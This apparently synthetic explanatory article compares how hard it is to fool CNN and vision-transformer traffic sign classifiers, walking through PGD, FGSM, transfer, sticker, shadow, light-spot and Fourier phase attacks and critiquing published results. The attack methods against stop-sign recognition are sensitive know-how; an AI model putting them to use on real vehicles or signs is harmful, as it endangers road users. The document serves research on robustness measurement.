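# Are traffic sign classifiers harder to attack when they use vision transformers instead of convolutional networks?

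## What is being compared, and what would count as a harder attack?

Traffic sign recognition is the part of a driving system that finds road signs in camera images and identifies what each one means, a task now done almost entirely by neural networks. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly shown that a small, deliberate change to a sign, or to its picture, can make a network misread it, for example by classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They developed most of these attacks on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image models that apply small learned filters across the picture. Newer sign classifiers often use vision transformers, which cut the picture into squares and let information pass directly between squares that are far apart. The two designs process a sign so differently that one would expect attacks to affect them differently. Which one is harder to attack can depend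 on what "harder" means, because the word has at least four measurable meanings that do not always favor the same design.

### Finding a sign and naming it

*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) divides sign recognition into detection and classification. A detector takes a whole street scene and returns the position of each sign in it. A classifier takes a cropped sign and returns one label from a fixed list, such as stop, yield or speed limit 45. An attacker can make a detector miss a sign or report one that isn't there, but can only make a classifier return the wrong label, because it always assigns a label to the crop it receives. Results on detectors should therefore be applied to classifiers only with caution. According to the survey, signs attract so much of this research because only a camera can read them, so a laser scanner cannot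 correct the mistake, and because anyone can print a sticker.

Two public datasets supply most of the pictures. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) holds 51,839 images of single signs in 43 classes, in sizes from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels. LISA, an American collection, has 47 kinds of sign, but a few kinds dominate it, so researchers usually use only a subset. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, kept the 17 most common. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, kept 16, and later papers often reuse their version, which has 6,834 images. A success rate "on LISA" can thus refer to tasks of quite different difficulty. Results on GTSRB can also involve altered data. Eykholt and colleagues had no German stop signs for their outdoor tests, so they replaced those in the dataset with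 American ones from LISA. The original GTSRB-CNN, which many later papers attack, was therefore trained on mostly German signs but American stop signs.

### One stop sign, three networks

A cropped image of a stop sign shows a red octagon with a white rim and four white letters. Each of these networks takes the image as a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, with three per pixel for red, green and blue.

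A CNN slides filters, which are small blocks of weights covering, for instance, 3×3 pixels, over that grid. At each position the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, the feature map. After training, one filter may respond to edges between red and white, and another to the slanted sides of the octagon. Each later layer applies filters to the feature maps of the layer before it. The square of the image that a value depends on is called its receptive field. With 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the receptive field is 3×3 pixels in the first layer, 5×5 in the second and 7×7 in the third. Pooling layers, which keep a single number for each small block, make it grow faster. The left and right rims of the octagon enter the same calculation only deep in the network, or in a final layer that connects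 all features with all classes. A pixel changed by an attacker therefore at first disturbs only the features around it. LISA-CNN, the small network that Eykholt and colleagues built, has three convolutional layers and one such final layer, and attack research has relied heavily on it and a few similar networks.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaced the sliding filters with a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image of H×W pixels into N = HW/P² squares of P×P pixels. The widely used ViT-B/16 has P = 16, so a 224×224 input yields 14×14 = 196 squares. Sign crops are usually smaller and need enlarging first, since a 32×32 crop, the usual input of the small sign CNNs, would give only four squares. The network turns each square into a token by flattening it into 16×16×3 = 768 numbers, multiplying them by a learned matrix and adding a learned vector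 that encodes the square's position. An extra token, which doesn't correspond to any square, collects the information that the last layer uses to compute the class.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in ViT-B, each built around self-attention. From every token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Write the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, and the operation is

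Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of tokens, high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of all the values. The formula comes from Vaswani and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who worked on language. They divided by √d because they suspected that large scores would push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes.

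The transformer differs from the CNN here in two ways. First, the token over the left rim of the octagon can draw on the token over the right rim in the very first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reached in their trained networks. Some attention heads (copies of the operation that run side by side in a layer) covered most of the image already in the lowest layers, while others stayed local, much as a CNN's early filters do. Second, the transformer's mixing weights depend on the image, whereas a CNN's filters stay the same for every image. An attacker who alters one square therefore changes both the value that its token passes on and the weight that other tokens give it, and some patch attacks exploit this.

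A ViT has fewer built-in constraints than a CNN, so it needs more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and without strong regularisation, the ViTs scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. After pre-training on 14 to 300 million images, they matched or beat the CNNs. GTSRB has only about 50,000 images, so there is good reason to build a traffic sign ViT from pre-trained weights. The finished classifier then differs from a small sign CNN in much more than architecture.

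*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) restores some of the locality. Swin starts from squares of 4×4 pixels, so the 224×224 stop sign becomes 56×56 = 3,136 tokens. Full attention would compare nearly ten million pairs of tokens in one layer. Swin reduces this to about 154,000 by restricting attention to windows of 7×7 tokens, which are 28 pixels on a side. Fixed windows would leave a letter T that straddles a boundary in two unconnected halves, so the next layer shifts the grid of windows by three tokens along each axis, and tokens from either side of the old boundary share a window. Between stages the network merges every 2×2 group of tokens into one, which shrinks the grid from 56×56 to 28×28, then 14×14, then 7×7, when a single window covers the whole sign. Swin computes attention as softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)V, where B is a learned term that depends on the relative position of two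 tokens.

Swin is useful for this comparison because it has a CNN's short reach in its early layers but a transformer's image-dependent weights. If reach matters more to an attacker, Swin should behave rather like a CNN, and if the weights matter more, it should behave like a ViT. The test is not quite clean, because Swin also differs from a ViT in its smaller squares and its merging steps.

Some sign classifiers contain a "spatial transformer", a module that estimates how far a sign is tilted, shifted or scaled and straightens the picture or the feature map accordingly. Despite its name, the module has no tokens and no self-attention, so an attack on a CNN that contains one is not evidence about vision transformers. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, rightly count their CNN-STN, a network of this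 type, among the CNNs. It has 855,487 parameters, compared with 86 million in ViT-B.

### What the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Given an image x with true label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that the model assigns x + δ a label other than y. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has the stricter goal of producing one chosen label, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. For faint digital changes, researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.03, lets each pixel value change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

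In a white-box attack the attacker holds the model's weights and can compute gradients, which tell how much the model's error would rise if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is the strongest attack that uses only this local, first-order information. One step, in slightly simplified notation from *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), is

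xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

xₜ is the image after t steps, θ is the model's weights, y is the true label, and J is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then keeps each value within ε of its value in the original image x. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value that moves the same way each time reaches its limit after four steps, and Π cancels any further movement in that direction.

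The PGD formula does not depend on the architecture, so a researcher can attack a CNN and a ViT with the same procedure and settings, as long as both have usable gradients. Equal settings do not guarantee equally good attacks, since a step size or loss that works well on one network may work poorly on another. As *RobustBench* (2020) explains, these attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still gets right, because a better attack could lower the figure but not raise it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular model or defence. It also recommends a quick check of whether accuracy drops to the level of guessing when the attack is allowed to change the image enough. If it does not, the attack is broken. The attack on a transformer has to pass this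 check before researchers can credit the architecture for any apparent resistance to PGD.

An attacker who doesn't have the model's weights must use a black-box attack. One way is to query the target model with altered images. Some targets return a confidence score for each class, so the attacker can detect even a slight fall in the score for "stop". Others return only the label, which gives the attacker much less information. The other way is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the change to the image on a different model, the surrogate, and tries it on the target. Papernot and colleagues combined the two in their 2017 work on GTSRB, which was the first black-box attack on sign classification according to a survey by Pavlitska and colleagues. They trained a surrogate on the labels that the target returned, attacked the surrogate, and then used the altered images on the target.

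### Attacks on a real sign

A change of a few 255ths in pixel values is often too faint for a camera to register, and an attacker can't change the background behind a road sign. Physical attacks therefore make larger changes and keep them on the sign. They also have to keep working as the car approaches and the viewing angle changes.

The usual answer to the moving viewpoint is expectation over transformation, from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary attack optimises the altered image x′ for a single view. Athalye and colleagues drew many simulated views t from a distribution T of rotations, distances, lighting and camera noise, and maximised the average

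E over t from T of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) ]

where P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label y* to that view. They 3D-printed a turtle with a shell pattern computed in this way. An ImageNet classifier, itself a CNN, labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. They also noted that the wider the range of views, the larger the change has to be. Two studies that simulate different ranges of views have thus set their attacks different tasks, even if both report "success under expectation over transformation".

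Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a white-box attack by Eykholt and colleagues, produces the well-known black and white stickers. It uses both simulated views and real photographs of the sign from various distances and angles. A mask keeps the change inside sticker-shaped areas, and a penalty discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce. LISA-CNN classified a real stop sign with these stickers as "speed limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car.

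The shadow attack of Zhong and colleagues darkens a triangle on the sign, without a sticker, and searches for the triangle position that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label. The search is black-box, meaning that it uses only the classifier's output scores to move a swarm of candidate triangles. In simulation, the attack multiplies the lightness of the pixels inside the triangle by a factor k without changing their colour, so a lower k means a darker shadow. The average shadow in a public collection of shadow photographs has k = 0.43. At that value, the attack caused errors on 98.2% of LISA test images and 90.5% of GTSRB test images.

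Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, used a bright spot instead of a shadow, like the spot that sunlight, a headlight or a flashlight throws on a sign. Brightening pixels by a fixed factor does not look right, because paint and reflective film respond differently to light, so they trained a small generator network to imitate the effect on a given sign. A black-box search then queried the classifier and moved a circular spot in the direction that increased the error. For real scenes, they adjusted the generator to video of the scene instead of using expectation over transformation. Like the sticker, turtle and shadow attacks, this one was developed on CNNs.

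### Four meanings of "harder"

The most common measure is the number of successful attacks at a fixed budget. Both models face the same attack with the same ε, sticker area or shadow darkness, and the one that makes fewer errors is harder to attack. The result depends heavily on what the researchers count. Eykholt and colleagues count a photograph only if the classifier gets the clean sign right from the same distance and angle, while Zhong and colleagues divide the number of successes by all test images. In their 2024 comparison, Pavlitska and colleagues count only hits on the attacker's chosen label, and they point out that a model with an attack success rate of zero could still be wrong every time. Such choices can reverse a ranking even when the kind of attack is the same. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped their sticker photographs at random, LISA-CNN was the easier target if only the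 chosen wrong label counted, at 70% of cases against 60% for GTSRB-CNN, but the harder one if any wrong label counted, at 90% against 100%.

The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. In the drive-through tests of Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, a camera moved towards printed stop signs with either an inconspicuous or a plainly visible pattern. Among networks trained on GTSRB, CNN-STN gave the attacker's label 0% of the time with the inconspicuous pattern and 100% with the visible one, while the small CNN's rate rose from 1.7% to 39%. The tests used single printed signs, so the exact rates are not very reliable, but a swing from 0 to 100% on one model is hard to explain as noise.

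A model can also be harder to attack in the sense that an attack needs a larger change to succeed. To measure this, the attacker searches for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, and the model that needs larger changes is the stronger one. For stickers or patches, the change is measured by their size. For pixel changes, the same search also gives robust accuracy at every budget. If d(x) is the smallest successful change for image x, then robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. The full curve of accuracy against budget is useful because two models' curves can cross, so that one model leads at a small ε and the other at a large one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on ImageNet, a general image classification dataset, and found that all ten moved by at least two places in the ranking as ε varied under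 the per-pixel budget. A paper that tests a CNN and a ViT only at ε = 8/255 reports just one point on each curve.

In a third sense, a classifier is harder to attack if a black-box attacker needs more queries to fool it. A sign classifier that is fooled after 30 queries is easier to attack than one that takes 3,000. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a separate curve for this, with success plotted against the number of queries or iterations. Success rates and query counts can rank models differently, as they did for the shadow attack. With a faint shadow (k = 0.65), it succeeded on 83.1% of images against LISA-CNN and 73.8% against GTSRB-CNN, which makes GTSRB-CNN the harder target. But successful attacks took slightly more queries on average against LISA-CNN (307) than against GTSRB-CNN (294). Because these averages leave out failed attacks, a model can look easy to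 attack when its most difficult images are never fooled, so query averages are safe to compare only alongside success rates.

Small gaps in such tables may be noise. Hsiao and colleagues attacked two CNNs on GTSRB daytime images. At 160 queries, the light attack fooled the first network on 68.4% of images and the second on 66.8%; at 200 queries, the figures were 66.8% and 68.3%. More queries should not make an attack less successful, so the first network's drop suggests noise of roughly a point or two, which is enough to explain the change in order. The difference between day and night was well outside that range. On LISA, with 400 queries, the first network was easier to fool than the second by day (86.5% against 76.5%) but harder at night (90.3% against 99.2%).

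The last sense is worse transfer, meaning that changes computed on a surrogate fail more often on the target. This measure comes closest to the situation of an attacker who puts a sticker on a public sign without knowing which cars will pass. It is also the easiest to misread, because it depends on both models. A low transfer rate may mean that the target is robust, or only that it differs from the surrogate. If researchers compute every attack on a CNN, a transformer can look robust simply because it is not a CNN. Telling the two explanations apart requires computing attacks on surrogates from both families and testing them on targets from both.

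An invented example puts the measures side by side. Suppose that a laboratory tests two sign classifiers, A and B, on the same images and gets these results:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Harder to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without any attack | 99% | 90% | (not an attack) |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 | 70% | 66% | A |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 | 20% | 35% | B |
| Budget at which half of all images are wrong | 3.6/255 | 4.5/255 | B |
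| Median queries per successful black-box attack | 900 | 300 | A |
| Success of attacks transferred from a third model | 15% | 30% | A |

The rows of the table are consistent with one another. A's accuracy starts high and falls steeply, B's starts lower and falls more slowly, and the two curves cross somewhere above 2/255. Which row matters most depends on the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically reverse-engineer a vehicle's systems and recover a close copy of its model, and for that attacker the rows on robust accuracy and budget matter most. The queries row matters most for an attacker who can feed images to the classifier but cannot inspect its internals, and the transfer row for one who has stickers and no access at all.

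The other rows of the table are hard to interpret without the first. At a budget of 2/255, A goes from 99 correct images out of 100 to 70, so the attack spoils 29 of 99, or 29.3%. B goes from 90 to 66, a loss of 24 of 90, or 26.7%. A is the stronger model by robust accuracy, but B is stronger by attack success rate on images that the model first got right. Part of A's lead in robust accuracy comes from reading more signs correctly before the attack. CNNs and transformers can differ in the same way. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained classifiers from both families on GTSRB with the same schedule and data. On unattacked signs ResNet-18, a CNN, scored 96.0%, while ViT-B/16 scored 99.0% and Swin-T, a small Swin, 99.5%. A transformer that leads this CNN by three points under attack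 may owe the whole lead to its higher accuracy on unattacked signs.

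## Are transformer sign classifiers harder to fool when the attacker has full access to the model?

There is no good answer yet for traffic signs. The most direct study ran the same white-box attack on a CNN and a ViT, but the perturbation budget was so large that both networks failed on almost every image. Studies with smaller budgets have each tested only one of the two families. On general photographs, transformers usually resist very faint pixel changes somewhat better than CNNs, but this advantage disappears by a perturbation size of about 2/255. Transformers can be easier to fool than CNNs when the attacker alters the coarse structure of the picture instead of individual pixels.

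### Both networks fail at 51/255

In *VISAT*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs from around the world. They cropped the signs from the photographs and kept Mapillary's 401 classes, which separate national variants of the same sign. The training set has 242,263 crops and the test set has 30,283. They compared ResNet-152, a CNN with 152 layers, with ViT-B/32, a ViT that divides each 224×224 image into 49 squares of 32×32 pixels. Both networks started from ImageNet weights and went through the training images 50 times with the same initial learning rate.

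A PGD attack with ε = 0.2 and 20 steps of size 0.01 raised ResNet-152's error from 7.50% to 99.96% and ViT-B/32's from 6.99% to 100.00%. The final difference of 0.04 percentage points is about 12 of the 30,283 test images.

A budget of 0.2 is 51/255, more than six times the common 8/255. It lets the attacker change a mid-grey value of 128 to anything from 77 to 179. If two neighboring areas differ by less than 0.4 in brightness, the attacker can raise one, lower the other and erase the edge between them. A faded or shaded sign may not have much more contrast than that. At this budget, the attacker can beat a strong network as completely as a weak one, so the test cannot show which is harder to fool.

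The result is still a useful check on the attack. Accuracy collapsed on both networks, so nothing in the ViT stops the attack from using its gradients.

### The budgets at which the families differ

Measurements on general photographs show that 51/255 is far above the informative range of attack budgets. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked pretrained ImageNet networks at budgets from 0.1/255 to 3/255. They used PGD with 20 steps and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. The table gives the share of images each network misclassified under attack, including those it misclassified without an attack.

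| Budget ε | ViT-B/16, PGD | ResNet-50, PGD | ViT-B/16, FGSM | ResNet-50, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 22.6% | 35.8% | 19.1% | 27.5% |
| 0.3/255 | 63.6% | 86.3% | 38.7% | 63.1% |
| 0.5/255 | 86.5% | 97.9% | 52.8% | 77.6% |
| 1/255 | 97.5% | 99.5% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| 3/255 | 99.9% | 100% | 79.7% | 93.9% |

Under PGD, the ViT's lead shrinks from almost 23 points at 0.3/255 to two points at 1/255 and a tenth of a point at 3/255. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) reports the same pattern for Swin-T and ResNet-18, again on general images, using an attack closely related to PGD. At 0.25/255, the attack fooled Swin-T on 54.5% of images and ResNet-18 on 65.2%. The rates were 93.7% and 99.6% at 1/255, and both were 100% at 4/255 and above.

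An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so an attacker could not save a change of 0.3/255. The transformer's lead is thus widest at attack budgets too small to save in such a file. Researchers can learn something about the networks from this lead, but it would offer little protection against an attacker who can change every pixel by one or two steps.

The ViT looks more robust under FGSM than under PGD. At 3/255, it still classifies a fifth of the images correctly under FGSM, but almost none under PGD. A study that used only FGSM would report a 14-point lead for the ViT that disappears when the attack takes a few more steps.

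Errors that a model makes without any attack can also distort the comparison. Benz and colleagues note that some ViTs look weaker than CNNs at the smallest attack budget, 0.1/255. At that budget, a large ViT trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes misclassified 44.9% of images, compared with 35.8% for ResNet-50. But the ViT misclassified 20.8% without any attack, and ResNet-50 only 7.0%. The attack therefore added 24.1 percentage points of error for the ViT and 28.8 for ResNet-50, so the ViT was more robust by this measure.

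### Small budgets on traffic signs

*Robust Transformer with Locality Inductive Bias and Feature Normalization* (Nejati Manzari, Kashiani and colleagues, 2023) reports white-box attacks on GTSRB at a budget that appears suitably small. It gives a maximum change of 1 and, for PGD, five steps of 0.5, but doesn't state the scale. The scale is probably 0 to 255, which means ε = 1/255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a change of 1 would let the attacker replace any image with any other.

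Their own network, Locality-in-Locality (LNL), builds on a transformer that splits each square into smaller squares and runs attention both inside the squares and between them. In a standard transformer, a small feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. LNL lays the tokens back out as a grid at this point and slides a small filter over them, so that each token also mixes with its neighbors. This is a convolution, the basic operation of a CNN. The larger models in the study have between 21 and 29 million parameters and scored as follows:

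| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVT-Small | 96.8% | 21.4% | 2.4% |
| T2T-ViT-t-14 | 98.0% | 21.7% | 4.9% |
| TNT-S | 97.1% | 21.2% | 6.8% |
| Swin-T | 96.8% | 20.2% | 7.8% |
| RVT-S | 97.2% | 46.1% | 25.3% |
| LNL-S | 98.2% | 64.5% | 45.7% |
| LNL-S with MoEx | 99.1% | 77.8% | 59.4% |

MoEx is a training method that gives one image's features the mean and spread of another's. The study tested only transformers, so it doesn't show whether they are harder to attack than CNNs. It does show that the answer could depend heavily on which transformer is used. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 2.4% to 59.4% among networks of similar size that all classified at least 96.8% of clean signs correctly. That range is more than twice the largest PGD gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 on photographs.

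The effect of the added convolution counts against the idea that transformers are robust because they differ from CNNs. When Nejati Manzari and colleagues put the same filter into three other transformers, accuracy under FGSM rose from 10.2% to 33.3% for a small T2T-ViT, from 20.2% to 26.8% for Swin-T and from 10.8% to 13.0% for PVT-Tiny. However, they tested these variants only with FGSM, the attack most likely to overstate robustness. LNL's 45.7% under PGD may also be too high, because the attack had only five steps and they did not report whether accuracy eventually collapses at larger budgets. LNL was also trained from scratch, while the networks it was compared with started from ImageNet weights, so they differ in more than the filter.

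More recent sign studies do not supply the missing half of the comparison. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) attacked three CNNs on GTSRB (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) with FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.03 and 0.05. Under FGSM at 0.03, all three lost only a modest amount of accuracy. Swin-T fell from 96.8% to 20.2% at a little over an eighth of that budget, but this gap is weak evidence that CNNs are harder to fool. The two teams trained and attacked their networks separately, and differences in image size or attack code could easily produce it. *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) tested a single CNN on all 47 LISA classes with FGSM and PGD, and found that its accuracy fell sharply as the budget grew.

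MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained networks suited to this comparison (ResNets, a ViT and a Swin) on both GTSRB and LISA, but left attacks with direct access to the model to future work. A short experiment with networks like these could fill that gap by running PGD on all of them at budgets from perhaps 0.25/255 to 8/255 and plotting the curves.

### Can a ViT shrug off images made to fool a ResNet?

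Yu and colleagues also tested each network on the images they had computed to fool the other. This is a transfer attack, but its results seem to favor the transformer more than any others in the study. ViT-B/32 misread 8.26% of the images made to fool ResNet-152, only 1.27 percentage points more than without an attack, while ResNet-152 misread 99.96% of the images made to fool the ViT. They conclude that attacks computed on the ResNet are ineffective against the ViT, but attacks computed on the ViT still work on the ResNet.

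Photographs show a milder asymmetry of this kind. At a budget of 16/255, Benz and colleagues found that adversarial images computed on ResNet-50 raised ViT-B/16's error from 9.3% to 17.7%, while those computed on ViT-B/16 raised ResNet-50's from 7.0% to 31.7%. This makes the direction of the sign result believable, but it doesn't support an asymmetry as large as the one found for signs.

The first oddity is that ResNet-152's error on the images made to fool it is also 99.96%. For the two rates to match to two decimals, the error counts can differ by at most about three signs out of 30,283. This could have an innocent explanation, since a network that gives the same label to every heavily altered image would make the same number of errors on both sets. Another ResNet in the study behaved much like that. It had frozen feature layers and four outputs, for a sign's color, shape, symbol and text,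 and it got the color wrong on 99.62% of images in each of the eight attacked sets, whichever network and output the attack had targeted.

The appendix is harder to explain away. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the figures in the main text come from one of the five. Averaged over all five, the ViT's error on ResNet-made images is 87.36%. But if one run gave 8.26% and the other four gave the maximum of 100%, the average would be

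(8.26 + 4 × 100) / 5 = 81.65%

so the two figures cannot both be right. The ViT's white-box figure has the same problem. The appendix gives an average of 85.10% with a standard deviation of 6.44. Among five numbers, none can lie more than two standard deviations from the average, which puts the highest possible run below 98%, yet the main text reports 100.00%.

Results for the four-output networks, which name a sign's attributes instead of its class, add to the doubt. For networks with all layers trained, the main text reports errors under white-box attacks on the color output of 54.87% for the ResNet and 99.98% for the ViT, which would make the ResNet much harder to fool. The five-seed averages reverse that order, with 97.77% for the ResNet and 60.92% for the ViT. In the appendix, each network's error is also identical to four decimals whether the attacked images came from the ResNet or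 the ViT. A mix-up of image sets during evaluation would produce this pattern, although Yu and colleagues do not mention one. They have released their code, so someone could rerun the test. Until then, neither the one-way transfer nor any ranking of the two networks is safe to rely on.

### Why resisting noise is different

The same benchmark's results on ordinary image corruption are more reliable. Yu and colleagues damaged the test signs with ImageNet-C, a standard toolkit of 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. These corruptions imitate what sensors, weather and file compression do to a picture, and nobody optimizes them against a network.

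| Corruption | ResNet-152 error | ViT-B/32 error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50% | 6.99% |
| Noise | 36.26% | 13.65% |
| Weather | 30.13% | 23.63% |
| Digital | 13.81% | 12.65% |
| Blur | 8.50% | 7.58% |

The five-seed averages agree with the table here. The ResNet's error was 16.9% under the weakest Gaussian noise and 50.8% under the strongest, compared with 8.1% and 25.6% for the ViT. Differences between seeds were far smaller than these gaps. Benz and colleagues also found that a ViT did better on corrupted photographs. ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 with extra pre-training were almost equally accurate on clean ImageNet pictures, at 81.4% and 81.2%, but on corrupted ones the ViT scored 58.9% and the ResNet 52.0%.

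It is tempting to read the noise row as evidence that the ViT would also resist an attacker. A little algebra shows why that doesn't follow. Let g be the gradient of the loss with one entry gᵢ per pixel value. A small change δ then raises the loss by about

g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

If noise randomly moves each value up or down by ε, about half the terms gᵢδᵢ are positive and half are negative. They mostly cancel, and their sum typically has a size of ε√(g₁² + … + gₙ²). An attacker who knows g picks the sign of every δᵢ to match gᵢ, so nothing cancels and the sum is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). If all entries of g have the same size, the attacker's sum is √n times as large as the typical noise sum, or about 388 times for a 224×224 color image, which has n = 150,528 values.

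Real gradients are uneven, which makes the factor smaller, and the approximation becomes inaccurate at large ε. But the order of magnitude still explains how the ViT can lose fewer than seven points of accuracy to noise and nearly all its accuracy to PGD. By this estimate, random noise of ±51/255 does about as much harm as an attack limited to an eighth of a brightness step. A network that is twice as robust to random noise still has a direction in which it is most vulnerable, and PGD searches for that direction in each network separately.

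A transformer can also handle corrupted pictures better than a CNN without resisting attacks better. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a test by Bai and colleagues, who gave a CNN and a transformer of similar size the same training on ImageNet. The two models no longer differed in how well they resisted attacks, but the transformer still did better on corrupted pictures.

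### Coarse shapes and fine texture

The best-known explanation for the transformers' lead at tiny perturbation budgets is that CNNs depend more on the high frequencies in an image, and transformers more on the low ones. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. On a stop sign, the low frequencies carry the red octagon against its background, and the high frequencies carry the edges of the letters and the grain of the surface. PGD on pixels tends to add fine grain, so if the explanation is right, it will hurt a CNN more.

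Benz and colleagues tested the idea by filtering photographs. The CNNs lost accuracy more steeply than the ViTs when the filter removed fine detail (high frequencies), while the ViTs lost accuracy most steeply when it removed coarse content (low frequencies). The ResNet-50 with extra pre-training was more accurate than the large ViT when the filter removed little fine detail, but less accurate when only coarse content remained.

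MLP-Mixer, another network in the same study, does not fit the frequency explanation. It processes the image in square patches like a ViT but has no self-attention. It responded to the filters similarly to the CNNs, so it should be about as easy to attack as they are. Yet under PGD at 0.3/255 it misclassified 63.4% of the images, almost the same share as ViT-B/16 (63.6%) and far fewer than ResNet-50 (86.3%), so something other than frequency must be protecting it.

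Benz and colleagues examined another possible explanation, that a CNN responds to a feature in the same way wherever it appears. They trained three small networks to tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one. Fooling the CNN took a change of size 12.6 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), with stripes repeated all over the picture. Fooling a plain fully connected network took 25.1, and fooling a ViT took 27.8. The fully connected network also lacks attention, so most of the gap between the CNN and the ViT in this toy case came from how the CNN works rather than from attention. The experiment used only two training images, so it is an illustration at best, and the researchers themselves call the link vague.

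Filtering shows what a network can do without. It does not show what an attacker could do with the frequencies that the network needs. Kim, Kim and Lee, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore attacked the waves directly, again on general photographs. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Writing the Fourier transform of image X as M·e^(jφ), with M for the magnitudes and φ for the phases, they compared three white-box attacks. One multiplied M, one added a change to φ, and one added a change to the pixels as PGD does. All three minimized

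λ · L2(X′, X) − CE(f(X′), y)

where L2 measures the difference between the attacked image X′ and the original, CE is the classification loss of the network f for the true label y, and λ sets the balance between staying faint and causing an error. Running λ from 1 to 1,000,000 gave a curve of success against visible damage instead of a single point.

Which models were harder to fool depended on the attack. Changing the pixels was the strongest attack on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while changing the phase was the strongest on the ViTs and Swin-B. When the changes were large enough for most attacks to succeed, the transformers were at least as hard to fool as the ResNets through pixels but easier to fool through magnitude or phase. This pattern no longer held for the faintest changes, where some transformers resisted magnitude or phase attacks about as well as the ResNets.

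The damage from the phase attack was also concentrated where the explanation predicts, in the high frequencies for ResNet-50 and the low frequencies for ViT-B and Swin-B. When Kim and colleagues restricted the attack to high frequencies, it became more effective against ResNet-50 and much less effective against ViT-B. They also combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B gave the label of the photograph that supplied the phases in 33.9% of cases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. Because ViT-B relies more on phase, an attacker who changes the phase can do it more harm.

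Kim and colleagues offer a second, geometric reason. A pixel attack adds δ to the image, which moves it along a straight line. In ViT-B and Swin-B, the internal features turned sharply along such a line, and part of the change went in a direction that didn't help the attack. Under the phase attack, the features followed a much straighter path. The transformers may therefore resist pixel attacks partly because of a mismatch between the attack and the network, which a better-suited attack can avoid.

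Although Swin-B's early layers only combine information from nearby parts of the image, it was most vulnerable to phase changes, like the ViTs, rather than to pixel changes, like the ResNets. It was even easier to fool than the ViTs through phase and magnitude. DeiT, a ViT with a different training method, was most vulnerable to phase changes when trained without a CNN teacher, but to pixel changes when it had learned partly by imitating a CNN. The preference for low or high frequencies can therefore come from training as well as architecture.

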